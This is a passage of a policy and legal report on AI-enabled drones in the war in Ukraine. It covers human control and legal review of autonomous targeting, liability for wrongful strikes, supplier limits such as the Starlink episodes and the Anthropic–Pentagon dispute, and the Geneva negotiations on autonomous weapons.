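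A crew may not launch until it has confirmed every point on the checklist or a superior commander has authorised the launch. Read literally, this rule lets a commander waive any point, including the operator's final decision.

Before striking, crews should, where feasible, confirm the target through at least two independent sources, such as visual observation, intelligence or electronic reconnaissance. A detector's label on the operator's own video would hardly count as a second source.

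If there is doubt about whether a target is military, the crew must suspend the attack until someone verifies the target. Some doubt nearly always remains, and the guidelines don't specify how much is enough to require suspending the attack.

The guidelines' wording ranges from "must" to "recommended", and its strength doesn't always match that of the underlying law. The table compares them with Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war that binds both Ukraine and Russia.

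| | Guidelines | Additional Protocol I |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | Must cover the target and the moment of attack | No rule in these terms |
| Verification | Two independent sources where feasible | Everything feasible, with no number of sources |
| Doubt | Suspend the attack until someone verifies the target | Presume that people are civilians and that normally civilian objects are not in military use |
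| Legal review of new weapons | Recommended | Compulsory |
| Mission logs | Recommended | No specific rule |
| Lost link | The system should enter a safe mode | No specific rule |

The recommended logs include the date, place, military objective, munitions and result of each mission. Crews should also keep the video, the telemetry and the commands they sent. Swissinfo reports that the army stores videos of strikes, which helps hold pilots accountable. But records may be poorest for flights without a link to the pilot, when the software operates with the least human control.

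### Safe mode and the Hornet

Under the guidelines, an autonomous system that loses communication or control should automatically return to base, shut down or neutralise itself. According to The Insider, the Hornet instead attacks a target it chooses itself, so its default behaviour, if correctly reported, conflicts with the guidelines. The Straits Times' *The killing machines taking over men in Ukraine* (2026) also describes Hornets striking "without human intervention", but it is an opinion piece and adds little to the evidence. The Azov officer's account, in which the operator decides, would be consistent with the guidelines if the unit keeps to this practice when the link fails. Some Hornets have a programmable self-destruct mode, so a unit may be able to comply by changing a setting.

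Sending a drone to hunt for targets along a road is hard to reconcile with two other clauses in the guidelines. They require extra reconnaissance to verify a target's status before anyone uses an autonomous system, but a hunting drone finds its target after take-off. They also recommend a controlled environment where the level of civilian presence is known. Planners might know how much traffic a road 150 kilometres behind the front usually carries, but not who is in a particular van.

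Ukrainian commanders have reason to object to the safe-mode clause. If every drone returned to base when its link failed, Russian forces could turn back an attack by jamming alone.

The clause need not put them at that much of a disadvantage. It applies only to autonomous systems, so a drone with simple terminal guidance could still finish an attack on a target that its operator had chosen. Only a drone that had not yet received a target would have to turn back. But if the Hornet can select targets, the guidelines define it as autonomous at all times, and a literal reading would make it abandon even an attack that its operator had approved. A clearer rule would apply safe mode only when no person had approved the target.

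### The reported ban

In August 2026, UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* reported that defence ministry rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require people to verify targets in the final stages of interception. It also states that Ukraine has no official policy or framework on deploying AI-driven autonomous weapons. Both statements could be true if the ban is in an internal order or in instructions for particular weapons. The article does not give the rules' title, date or number.

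Small Wars Journal instead describes the ban as a prohibition on any use of AI during the final stage of interception. That can't be a general rule, because Ukraine openly buys drones whose software steers them over the last stretch, so UNITED24 Media's version is more plausible. "Interception" usually means destroying an aircraft or drone in flight, so the ban may have been written for air defence, and whether it covers attacks on trucks or soldiers is unclear. Even in air defence, the ban would be hard to reconcile with Octopus, the interceptor reportedly designed to attack without a person approving each target.

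The ministry does have binding orders on drones, but the ones it has discussed publicly are about how to operate the aircraft. Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence simplifies regulations for using UAVs* announced amendments to four of these orders. The changes simplified the rules for flights and maintenance, and exempted single-use drones and many small ones from the flight rules for state aviation. Some provisions will not apply until three months after martial law ends. The announcement does not indicate that the orders settle who may approve an attack.

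The ministry has also published a voluntary 122-page report on how it applies humanitarian law, with 50 practical examples. One of the ministry's lawyers called the report a way to show partners that Ukraine follows the law and can be trusted with weapons, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Delivery of humanitarian aid by drone and evacuation of civilians*. Such a report can describe good practice, but it doesn't give drone crews orders. The AI Regulation Roadmap that Ukraine published in October 2023 doesn't set rules for them either, because it does not explicitly regulate military use, according to The Cairo Review's *Governing AI Under Fire in Ukraine*.

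CSIS found that neither Ukraine's legislation nor its policy formally defined "autonomy" or "autonomous weapons system". The later Geneva Call guidelines define an autonomous system, but not officially. They take their definition of an unmanned system from a 2024 military doctrine, but cite no such authority for their definition of an autonomous one. Without an official definition, a ministry ban on "full autonomy" might or might not cover a drone that needs approval to attack while it has a link but attacks without approval when the link fails.

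Kateryna Bondar of CSIS gave a practical reason for the restriction in her March 2025 interview with Nover. She called human control "almost an official position". She said engineers could already combine a chip for recognising targets with one for autonomous flight, but the armed forces would not let the combined system run fully autonomously because it made too many mistakes and produced too many false positives. A restriction based on error rates is easier to abandon than a legal one, since commanders could drop it as soon as they believed the software was good enough.

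### Officials for and against full autonomy

In a 2025 submission to the UN on military AI, Ukraine warned that hasty use of underdeveloped AI in weapons, especially AI with "flawed target identification capabilities", could have indiscriminate effects and increase civilian casualties. It also warned that excessive reliance on AI could cause people to lose control over critical military processes, and that an arms race could produce weapons that operate without human intervention. Ukraine noted that it had endorsed the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which is not legally binding. The submission describes what the government considers dangerous, but does not set a procedure that brigades must follow.

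Danylo Tsvok of the ministry's AI centre has been cautious about full autonomy. In April 2026 he told the Associated Press that the goal was "not about reaching 100% autonomy" but about efficiency, though he also said that the future belonged to autonomous systems (Gatopoulos and Arhirova, *Ukraine bets on battlefield AI as the race for weapons autonomy intensifies*). Two months later he told Reuters that AI could eventually outpace people, who would then slow decisions down. Reuters reported that Ukraine's principle was to have a human in the loop on combat decisions. Tsvok did not propose dropping this principle, but he asked how people could keep up with the decisions such systems propose.

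Kyrylo Budanov, who heads President Zelenskyy's office, sounded more eager. He told the Kyiv Security Forum in April 2026 that simply building more drones no longer solved the problem, and he called for "a transition to autonomous systems capable of independently identifying targets" (Mazurenko, 2026, *Head of Zelenskyy's Office reveals Ukraine is preparing technological "presents" for Russians*). *Kyrylo Budanov Discussed Negotiations, Drone Technologies, and the Impact of Ukrainian Strikes* (Office of the President of Ukraine, 2026) adds that Ukraine had already developed such drones and that he wanted to scale them up. His words are compatible with a human in the loop, because a person could still approve the attack after the system identifies a target.

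Valery Churkin, a deputy defence minister, plans for the ministry's technology to include fully autonomous systems "that make their own decisions", according to dev.ua's *The Ministry of Defense is betting on creating fully autonomous systems*. Those decisions might concern routes or supplies as well as targets. Still, his plan is hard to reconcile with the position of Tsvok, who works for the same ministry and insists that full autonomy is not the goal.

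### Russian practice

Additional Protocol I requires Russian commanders to do everything feasible to verify their targets, regardless of their own regulations. Evidence from Russian weapons suggests that strike approval varies by drone. The operator of a Lancet or a Tyuvik chooses the target, but the V2U reportedly selects its target without authorisation. The Molniyas that Ukrainian experts examined had no antenna through which anyone could have authorised a strike.

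A single rule could cover all of these if the Russian military treats the decision to send a drone somewhere as approval of whatever it attacks there. Under that rule, whoever programmed the Molniya to fly to the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia would have approved the strike. The wreckage is also consistent with an exemption for units testing new drones, or with commanders deciding case by case.

In Geneva, Russia opposes binding rules on autonomous weapons, as do the United States and Israel, УНН reported in November 2026. This is weak evidence of what a Russian battalion commander is allowed to do, because a government can oppose a treaty and still restrict its own forces. The United States, for example, has a standing Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons.

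### Reviewing a weapon that keeps changing

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The Geneva Call guidelines recommend this review for each autonomous system before combat, along with technical certification and a test of the emergency shutdown.

Lawyers can review a new rifle model once, but a drone's software is harder to review because developers retrain it when the enemy changes camouflage or tactics. A unit may be flying a different version in June from the one lawyers examined in March. Reviewing every update would be slow, so the state has to decide which changes need a new review. A fix to the battery display would not need one, but adding "infantry" to the list of targets should, because the software would then have to deal with people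 who may be surrendering or wounded.

The phrase "some or all circumstances" also matters for image recognition, because a detector's precision varies by location. A careful review could allow a drone to choose targets at a military airfield but not on a town road, though the lawyers would need error rates for both places.

Brave1, Ukraine's state platform for defence start-ups, assesses each project for compliance with humanitarian law with the help of legal experts, and had evaluated more than 500 proposals by early 2025, according to The Cairo Review. A check on a proposal comes too early to replace a review of the finished weapon. The Article 36 duty also covers weapons that a state acquires from abroad, so it applies to Ukraine's use of the American-made Hornet.

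### Who answers for a wrongful strike

Under the rules the guidelines summarise, an operator can be criminally liable for carrying out an unlawful attack. A commander can be liable for ordering or approving one, or for failing to act on violations they knew or should have known about. Others can be liable for assisting, and the state is responsible for violations by its armed forces. Using an autonomous system does not remove any of this responsibility, but it can make a crime much harder to prove.

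Suppose a detector labels a farmer's old green lorry a military truck, the operator confirms it and the strike kills the farmer. To convict the operator of the war crime of attacking civilians under the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, a prosecutor would generally have to prove intent and knowledge. An operator who honestly believed that the lorry was military had neither, and the label on the screen supports that defence. The prosecutor would need other evidence, such as video of children climbing into the lorry or messages in which the operator complained that the software kept flagging farm vehicles.

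An operator who confirmed the label without looking may have been reckless rather than malicious. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians. The Rome Statute's general rule is usually read as requiring more, so the same act could be a crime before one court but not another.

The commander's liability is also uncertain. Commanders are normally liable for failing to control subordinates only if a subordinate committed a crime, and an operator who made an honest mistake may not have committed one. A prosecutor could instead argue that the commander personally ordered an indiscriminate attack by deploying software that could not tell civilian traffic from military traffic. That argument would depend partly on what the commander knew about the software's errors.

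Good records can give a commander that knowledge. If a unit's logs show that 20 of the last 50 vehicles flagged on a road were civilian, a commander who has read them can't credibly claim to have trusted the software. The guidelines recommend keeping such statistics and analysing them regularly, but a commander who fears prosecution has a reason not to collect them, since they could be used as evidence.

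When no operator confirmed the target, investigators have to look at the people who launched the drone and chose its settings. This can make responsibility clearer, because those people knew where they were sending the drone and may have known what it would do without a link to an operator. In Zaporizhzhia, the decision to send a drone to a petrol station in a city would be stronger evidence against the planners than anything the software did on arrival. On a supply route, the planners could say they were targeting army trucks, and the case would depend on how many civilian vehicles they expected there.

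A state can be responsible without proof of criminal intent. If its forces could have checked the lorry with a second drone but did not, the state has failed to take a feasible precaution, even if no individual committed a crime. If they took every feasible precaution and were still wrong, there may have been no violation, and the farmer's family may have no legal claim.

Which court could hear a case also depends on who fired. Russia is not a member of the International Criminal Court, but the court can try crimes that Russians commit on Ukrainian territory. Ukraine joined in 2025 but declared that for seven years it would not accept the court's jurisdiction over war crimes allegedly committed by its own nationals. Ukrainian courts can still try those cases under Article 438 of the Criminal Code.

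### Whether existing law is enough

People who think existing law is enough argue that its duties apply whatever the weapon. If software cannot distinguish an army truck from a bread van on a particular road, they say, letting it attack there is already unlawful, and a new treaty would only repeat the prohibition. They think the remaining work is to apply the old rules to new cases. *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy* (2026), a compendium by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, does this with realistic scenarios, although UNIDIR offers it as a reference for policymaking and not as proof that the law is complete.

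Critics reply that general duties leave too much room for excuses. The law requires "feasible" verification, and a commander can argue that nothing more was feasible once jamming had cut the link. The strongest answer is the rule on doubt, since being unable to check a vehicle is a reason not to attack it, but a court would still have to decide how much doubt there was. An explicit rule that a person must approve each target would be easier to enforce, because a prosecutor or investigator could prove a breach by showing that nobody had approved the target, without reconstructing what anyone believed.

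The Geneva Call guidelines partly support the critics. Their introduction states that current treaties and customary law do not explicitly regulate autonomous decision-making or how responsibility is divided among operators, commanders and manufacturers. It adds that the lack of clear regulations for Ukraine's forces creates a risk of violations. Two of the people who wrote the guidelines are military lawyers who work with the drones. In *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026) also call the framework "contested and incomplete", and consider human control alongside design limits and oversight throughout a weapon's life.

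Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said in August 2025 that the country's bitter experience allowed it to initiate new provisions of humanitarian law to fill gaps (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Ukraine, *Andrii Sybiha*, 2025). He was opening a conference on humanitarian law in general, so his statement does not commit Ukraine to any particular rule on AI.

In August 2026, the UN and the Red Cross renewed their joint appeal for new bans and restrictions on autonomous weapons, warning that "the risks have intensified" (Keaten, 2026, *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*). UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the world was close to crossing a "moral red line: the autonomous targeting of humans by machines". According to UNOG Newsroom's *Autonomous weapon controls*, the UN's own account of the appeal, there are unconfirmed reports that fully autonomous drones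 are already in use. Governments can restrict a weapon before anyone has proved its use, so the case for new rules does not depend on those reports.

The Cairo Review considers existing law essential but in need of interpretation, additions or reform. It rejects an outright ban on military AI because Russia would be unlikely to stop developing it. That is a reason for Ukraine to keep image recognition, but a weaker reason not to require a person to approve attacks on vehicles that may be civilian. Humanitarian law does not allow one side to drop its duties to civilians because the other side has done so.

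Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh who studies AI and war, doubts that an approval rule would achieve much. He told UNITED24 Media that the human-in-the-loop framework was "a nonsensical argument", because operators almost always face pressure to defer to the machine's speed and authority. Many participants in the experiments with military personnel rejected the machine's advice, which suggests that his claim is too sweeping. But an operator could comply with a bare approval rule by pressing a button without looking. Requiring the operator to record a second source before confirming would make that harder, but it would take time that a crew under jamming may not have.

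## What suppliers of software and data can control

A company that supplies military software can prohibit certain uses, but an army with an alternative can switch suppliers. In 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Claude without the limits that Anthropic, its maker, had set on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Anthropic kept its limits, and the Pentagon moved to other companies' models. In Ukraine, the contracts for the main foreign systems do not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether any supplier restricts which targets its software may be used to attack.

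Suppliers can influence an army through contract terms, technical access, training data and components. A contract can forbid a use, but the ban only works if the supplier finds out about a breach and is willing to act on it. Controlling technical access works faster, because a company that runs the software on its own servers or issues the accounts can block a request or cut off a customer. Whoever holds the training data decides which developers can use it and what their detectors learn to recognise. A manufacturer or its government can also withhold parts, such as the small computers that run detectors on drones.

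A company might sell a detector for finding tanks under a contract that forbids using it against people. If the detector runs on the company's servers, the company may notice that the customer has added "infantry" to the target list, and can block the change. If it runs on a chip inside a drone, the company may learn of the change only from a video of a strike, or never. Meta's licence for its LLaMA models forbids most users from using them for military purposes, but that has not stopped Russian developers from adapting LLaMA on closed systems.

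### Starlink

The best-known case of a supplier limiting operations in this war involved communications, not AI. Ukrainian forces depend heavily on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. In September 2022, Ukrainian sea drones lost their connection on their way to attack the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk said that Musk had secretly told engineers to switch off coverage near the Crimean coast. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on and that he had refused an urgent request to activate it. Isaacson then corrected his account to match Musk's.

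In either version, a company decided that an attack would not have the connection it needed. Refusing to extend a service is different from cutting one that soldiers are already using. Reuters reported in 2025 that Musk had also ordered such a cut in late September 2022, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in the south. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, openly acknowledged another restriction, saying the company had taken steps to stop Ukraine from controlling drones through Starlink. That limit evidently did not last in full, since the Azov corps now flies Hornet attack drones carrying Starlink terminals. In February 2026 SpaceX helped Ukraine restrict service to registered terminals, which cut off many that Russian units had obtained.

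Cutting a drone's connection does not always stop an attack. If The Insider is right that a Hornet chooses its own target after losing contact, switching off Starlink during a flight would leave the drone to select a target without an operator, and could cause the kind of autonomous attack the supplier wanted to prevent.

### Palantir and Perennial Autonomy

The Insider reports that Palantir has a small team of local specialists in Kyiv who adapt its software to the needs of the front and deal with government agencies. If the company withdrew them, the software might keep running, but Ukraine would find it harder to adapt. It is not known whether these specialists see the targets that Ukrainian officers enter, or whether Palantir can shut the software off remotely.

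Palantir's software is used in targeting for more than planning the routes of long-range drones. Lunden (2026) writes in *Palantir and Ukraine’s Brave1 have built a new AI “Dataroom”* that the company has helped Ukraine predict where to aim its fire. Palantir's contract terms elsewhere give only a faint idea of what Ukraine may have agreed to. Its standard terms for British public buyers generally restrict a service to the customer's own users and internal business purposes (Palantir, 2026). Such a clause controls who may use the software, but does not settle whether an officer may use it to select a bridge or a person as a target.

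Foreign governments can also act through suppliers. Ukraine's military does reconnaissance and targeting with MetaConstellation, a Palantir system that combines data from different satellites. In March 2025 the United States temporarily suspended Ukraine's access to a government service that provided American commercial satellite images. A suspension like this may prevent some strikes, but it may also lead planners to rely on older images, which would not show that a family had since moved into an abandoned building.

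Eric Schmidt's Perennial Autonomy, which makes the Hornet, has a more direct influence on what gets attacked. The company presumably chooses, at least at first, the reference pictures the drone compares with its camera view, the order in which it ranks targets and what it does when the link fails. Azov has already replaced the Hornet's propulsion and communications, but it is unclear whether a unit can also change the targeting software without the company's help. The company has not published its contracts or its rules for updates. As an American business, it generally needs the US government's permission to export weapons technology.

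A supplier's default settings can loosen human control as easily as tighten it. Schmidt, Perennial Autonomy's founder, does not seem inclined to use this influence to keep a person approving every strike. According to The Insider, he expects people to move from controlling each shot to supervising broadly and stepping in when necessary. He thinks competition could push states into autonomous weapons even if they would prefer stricter limits, and compares this with the race for chemical weapons in the First World War.

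Ukraine has bargaining power because foreign companies want its combat experience. The Insider calls the country Palantir's largest testing ground for military AI in modern combat. Personal relationships also matter. An anonymous expert at the Conflict Intelligence Team, a group that analyses the war, told The Insider that many initiatives were closely tied to Mykhailo Fedorov's own contacts. After Fedorov resigned as defence minister, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, invited him to join a project, but Fedorov chose to stay in Ukraine.

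### Who gets the combat data

Ukraine has clearer control over training data than over imported software. In January 2026 it launched Brave1 Dataroom, a secure platform where companies train and test models on ordinary and thermal images of aerial targets, including Shahed drones. Ukrainian defence developers can get access after a compulsory security check, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*. Fedorov said in May 2026 that more than 100 companies were using the platform to train over 80 models. His figures do not show how many of those models reached the front.

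The Dataroom runs on Palantir's software. Palantir is also one of the partners that will put the results into use, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine, Together With Palantir, Launches AI Platform for Drone Interception Development*. In its announcement, the ministry does not say whether Palantir can see the pictures or keep anything it learns from them, who owns a finished model, or whether the model's developer may sell it abroad.

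Avengers Labs has roughly 5 million labelled frames and matters more for attacks on people because its labels include infantry. It is also open to foreign companies, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. The Insider reports that companies can train models on the frames without direct access to sensitive information. The ministry can therefore turn a company away or end its access, but a model the company has already trained and taken away will keep working.

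The ministry could use the same control to reduce errors. If it labelled surrendering or wounded soldiers separately from those who are fighting, every company on the platform could train its detector to tell them apart. It could also refuse to release any model that had not passed a test on such pictures. Neither step appears in the ministry's public descriptions of the platform, and the terms companies accept are not public.

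Funding gives a foreign government less control than supplying software or data. Britain's defence ministry helps to fund Ukraine's Defence AI Centre, whose head, Danylo Tsvok, told Gatopoulos and Arhirova that such relationships were militarily and politically significant. The amount and any conditions have not been published. Britain could stop paying or ask for safeguards in return, but funding the centre does not let it block a strike.

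### Anthropic's two exceptions

The fullest public test of a supplier's limits on use took place in the United States. Anthropic had a military contract worth up to $200 million, and Claude was the first advanced model on the government's classified networks. The Pentagon, now also called the Department of War, wanted the right to use Claude for "all lawful purposes".

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, refused to let the company's models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. He thought such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but that today's most advanced models were "simply not reliable enough" for them. He did not object to partially autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine, and called them vital to the defence of democracy.

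The second exception was narrow enough that the military could still use Claude to analyse intelligence or rank possible targets for officers to approve. Claude's reported role in the Iran campaign therefore did not necessarily break Anthropic's terms.

The Pentagon said it did not intend to use AI for either purpose, but that companies had to permit every lawful use, as Michigan Public's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026) reports. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military, according to Tangermann's *After Banning Anthropic From Military Use, Pentagon Still Relying Heavily on It*. The Pentagon offered new contract wording, but Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the wording made "virtually no progress" on preventing either use.

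Officials also threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk and to invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to remove its safeguards. Amodei objected that the threats were contradictory, since they treated Claude as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered the whole government to stop using Anthropic's products, as Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reports, and Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon then cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using it as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

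In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) offered to keep supplying Anthropic's models to the military at nominal cost, with engineers to support them, until the change of supplier was complete. Anthropic could have done real damage by cutting the military off in the middle of a war, but it promised not to.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Trump's order. It says its rules forbid any use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The contract clause it published in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) is weaker. It permits "all lawful purposes" and bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

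The clause would therefore forbid little if Pentagon policy required little human control. The current directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which does not require a person to approve each target. OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to the laws and policies in force at signing, even if they change later. But in the published clause, the dated reference to the directive appears in a sentence about testing, so it is unclear how firmly the contract fixes the rule on human control.

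OpenAI relies more on technical access. Its models run only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones. It controls its own safety software and involves staff with security clearances. OpenAI also says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms. These arrangements are stronger than a written promise alone because the company can see and block some uses.

OpenAI overstates the case when it says that its models cannot power autonomous weapons because they run only in the cloud. A model in a distant data centre could in principle choose targets for a drone that has a working link, although jamming makes this impractical over much, but not all, of the Ukrainian front. A cloud-only model could also influence which targets officers approve.

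### The courts and the replacement of Claude

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the government had used two different laws. On 27 August a federal judge in California ruled for the company, finding that the Pentagon's action was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon in the other case, by two votes to one.

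Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing tasks the military considered authorised (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The court based its ruling on what a supplier might do with its technical access, even though Anthropic had offered to keep Claude running.

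Both sides also based arguments on AI's unreliability. Anthropic argued that an unpredictable model should not select and attack targets alone. At a hearing in May, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao suggested that this unpredictability also gave the military reason to distrust the company that controlled the model. "This is a fundamental black box," Rao said, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

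Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. A week later, 17 former national security officials filed a brief in support (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). They argued that the security label was a pretext because the Pentagon had announced the penalty on social media before preparing any formal justification. The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to do so.

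Meanwhile, the Pentagon continued replacing Claude. According to Scientific American, this took months because Claude was built into many systems and any replacement had to pass security reviews before it could handle classified work. The magazine also notes that every model fails in its own ways. An officer who has learned which of Claude's summaries to doubt has to learn this again for another model, so errors may be especially likely just after a switch.

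On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's tools and that the Maven targeting platform had switched "months ago". He also said Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools by early October.

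Anthropic thus kept its limits as rules for its own product, but they constrained the Pentagon for only about seven months. They would have constrained it for longer if every capable supplier had insisted on the same terms or if Congress had written them into law. Michael said the Pentagon's first aim was to have several models available, which protects the military if one company falls behind but leaves each company with less power to refuse.

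Ukraine could not copy this response as easily. It has less money, and a drone brigade in battle cannot wait seven months for a replacement. But Ukraine already builds DELTA and many of its guidance modules at home, and it can fall back on publicly downloadable models without needing a supplier's permission.

### Chips in Russian drones

Manufacturers have little control over parts they have already sold. Investigators have found Nvidia's Jetson Orin computers in the wreckage of Russian Shahed, V2U and Molniya drones. Nvidia stopped selling to Russia in 2022, and American and European export controls cover such electronics. But the Jetson is a small civilian product that distributors sell around the world, and traders in third countries can resell it to Russia. Once inside a drone, it runs without contacting Nvidia, so the company cannot switch it off.

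Export controls have made it slower and more expensive for Russia to obtain Western electronics, but they have not stopped the supply. The Kyiv School of Economics estimated that in the first ten months of 2023 Russia's imports of goods important to its weapons production were only about 10 per cent below their level before the sanctions. This figure is now old and covers far more than AI chips. More recently, the use of a computer in the Molniya suggests that Russia can still obtain such computers, since it would be unlikely to fit many cheap, single-use drones with a part it could hardly replace. But the known examples may come from a small test series.

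A shortage of chips would not guarantee fewer mistakes either. Russian engineers might put a smaller model on a weaker processor, and that model could be worse at telling a military truck from a civilian one. Export controls can limit how many such drones Russia builds, but they can't control how carefully Russia uses them.

### Who should set the limits

Supporters of supplier limits argue that the developer often knows best how a model fails, because it has seen thousands of test results while a general may have seen only a convincing demonstration. Suppliers can also act before lawmakers do, which matters because the law of war has no explicit rule that a person must approve each target. The 17 former officials said the Pentagon had never reconciled its demand for lethal autonomous weapons with America's commitment to use military AI in line with international law.

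The opposing case starts from democratic responsibility, because voters can remove a government but not the head of a technology company. Thayer (2026) makes a practical objection in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but says that an army cannot plan properly if an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. The Sevastopol attack supports this concern. No one in Ukraine had elected Musk, and Ukrainian commanders had no court or minister they could appeal to in time.

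Anthropic's dispute differed from the one over Sevastopol because the company stated its limits in advance and said it had never objected to a particular operation. Amodei agrees that the military, not private companies, should make military decisions. An army can plan around a known limit or buy from someone else, but an unexpected refusal during an attack may endanger its soldiers. Suppliers therefore have a much stronger case for setting limits before a sale than during an operation.

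Leaving the choice to elected governments works only if people can see what those governments choose. Ukraine's defence ministry could publish the limits it requires and write them into its contracts. For example, it could require every hunting drone to have the safe mode that the Geneva Call guidelines recommend for when a drone loses its link. The manufacturer would build in the limit, but the government would have to defend it to soldiers who lose targets when jamming triggers the safe mode.

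## Negotiations on autonomous weapons

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, and states have not agreed to negotiate one. In November 2026 they agreed to spend two years drafting an international "instrument" on such weapons, but left open whether it will be legally binding. In September, an expert group had adopted a description of the weapons under discussion. It appears to cover a drone that selects its own target after losing its link. It excludes terminal guidance toward a target an operator has chosen, and probably a language model that ranks targets for a commander.

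### Thirteen years of talks

The talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 members that restricts particular kinds of weapon through separate protocols. Each protocol binds only the states that join it. Members took up autonomous weapons in 2013 and set up a group of governmental experts in 2016. The group works by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision.

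In 2023 members told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). An instrument can be anything from a treaty to a political declaration, so states that wanted a treaty and states that opposed one could work on the same draft. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, wrote the draft and revised it over three years, which included 30 days of formal meetings.

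The UN General Assembly decides by majority vote, so no state has a veto, but its resolutions on autonomous weapons are not binding. In resolution 80/57, the Assembly reaffirmed that states must not use any weapon that cannot comply with humanitarian law. It also warned that autonomous weapons could spread to armed groups, and acknowledged that new technologies might help protect civilians in some circumstances. In 2025, 156 states backed the draft resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty.

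On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee went further and called on CCW members to start negotiating an instrument. The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, according to a Japanese news report (日本時事新聞, *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く*, 2026). The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. In den Bosch said in March that states would realistically miss that deadline, ThePrint reported.

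### What the September text covers

The expert group adopted its text by consensus on 4 September 2026. The day before, the French delegate reminded colleagues that the text was not a treaty, and Portugal's delegate added that the group was not developing new law either (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, transcript, 2026).

Paragraph 25 describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system", resulting in loss of life. The description excludes cases in which the person who plans or carries out an attack determines the specific target and timing.

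The definition's scope depends largely on the word "combination". Earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components, which suggested parts the weapon needs to work. The final version requires only that the components operate together. In den Bosch said the meaning had not changed, but Aurel Sari doubts this in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). In a modern network, a sensor may spot a target, a program elsewhere may confirm it and a third system may strike it, and these roles can change from one attack to the next. Sari argues that a literal reading could cover any component that can contribute to such an attack. States might then have to give a data-analysis program the legal review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires for new weapons.

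### Prohibitions, restrictions and human control

The text affirms that humanitarian law and its existing prohibitions apply to autonomous weapons, but adds no ban on any type of them. The ICRC concluded that the group had failed to agree on the content of prohibitions or restrictions and had only confirmed general principles of law (日本時事新聞).

The draft the group received in July prohibited the use of autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires, according to an August working paper (ICRC, 2026). The ICRC later noted that a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons had broad support but did not reach the final text. By In den Bosch's account, the text still requires that people can understand how an autonomous weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances.

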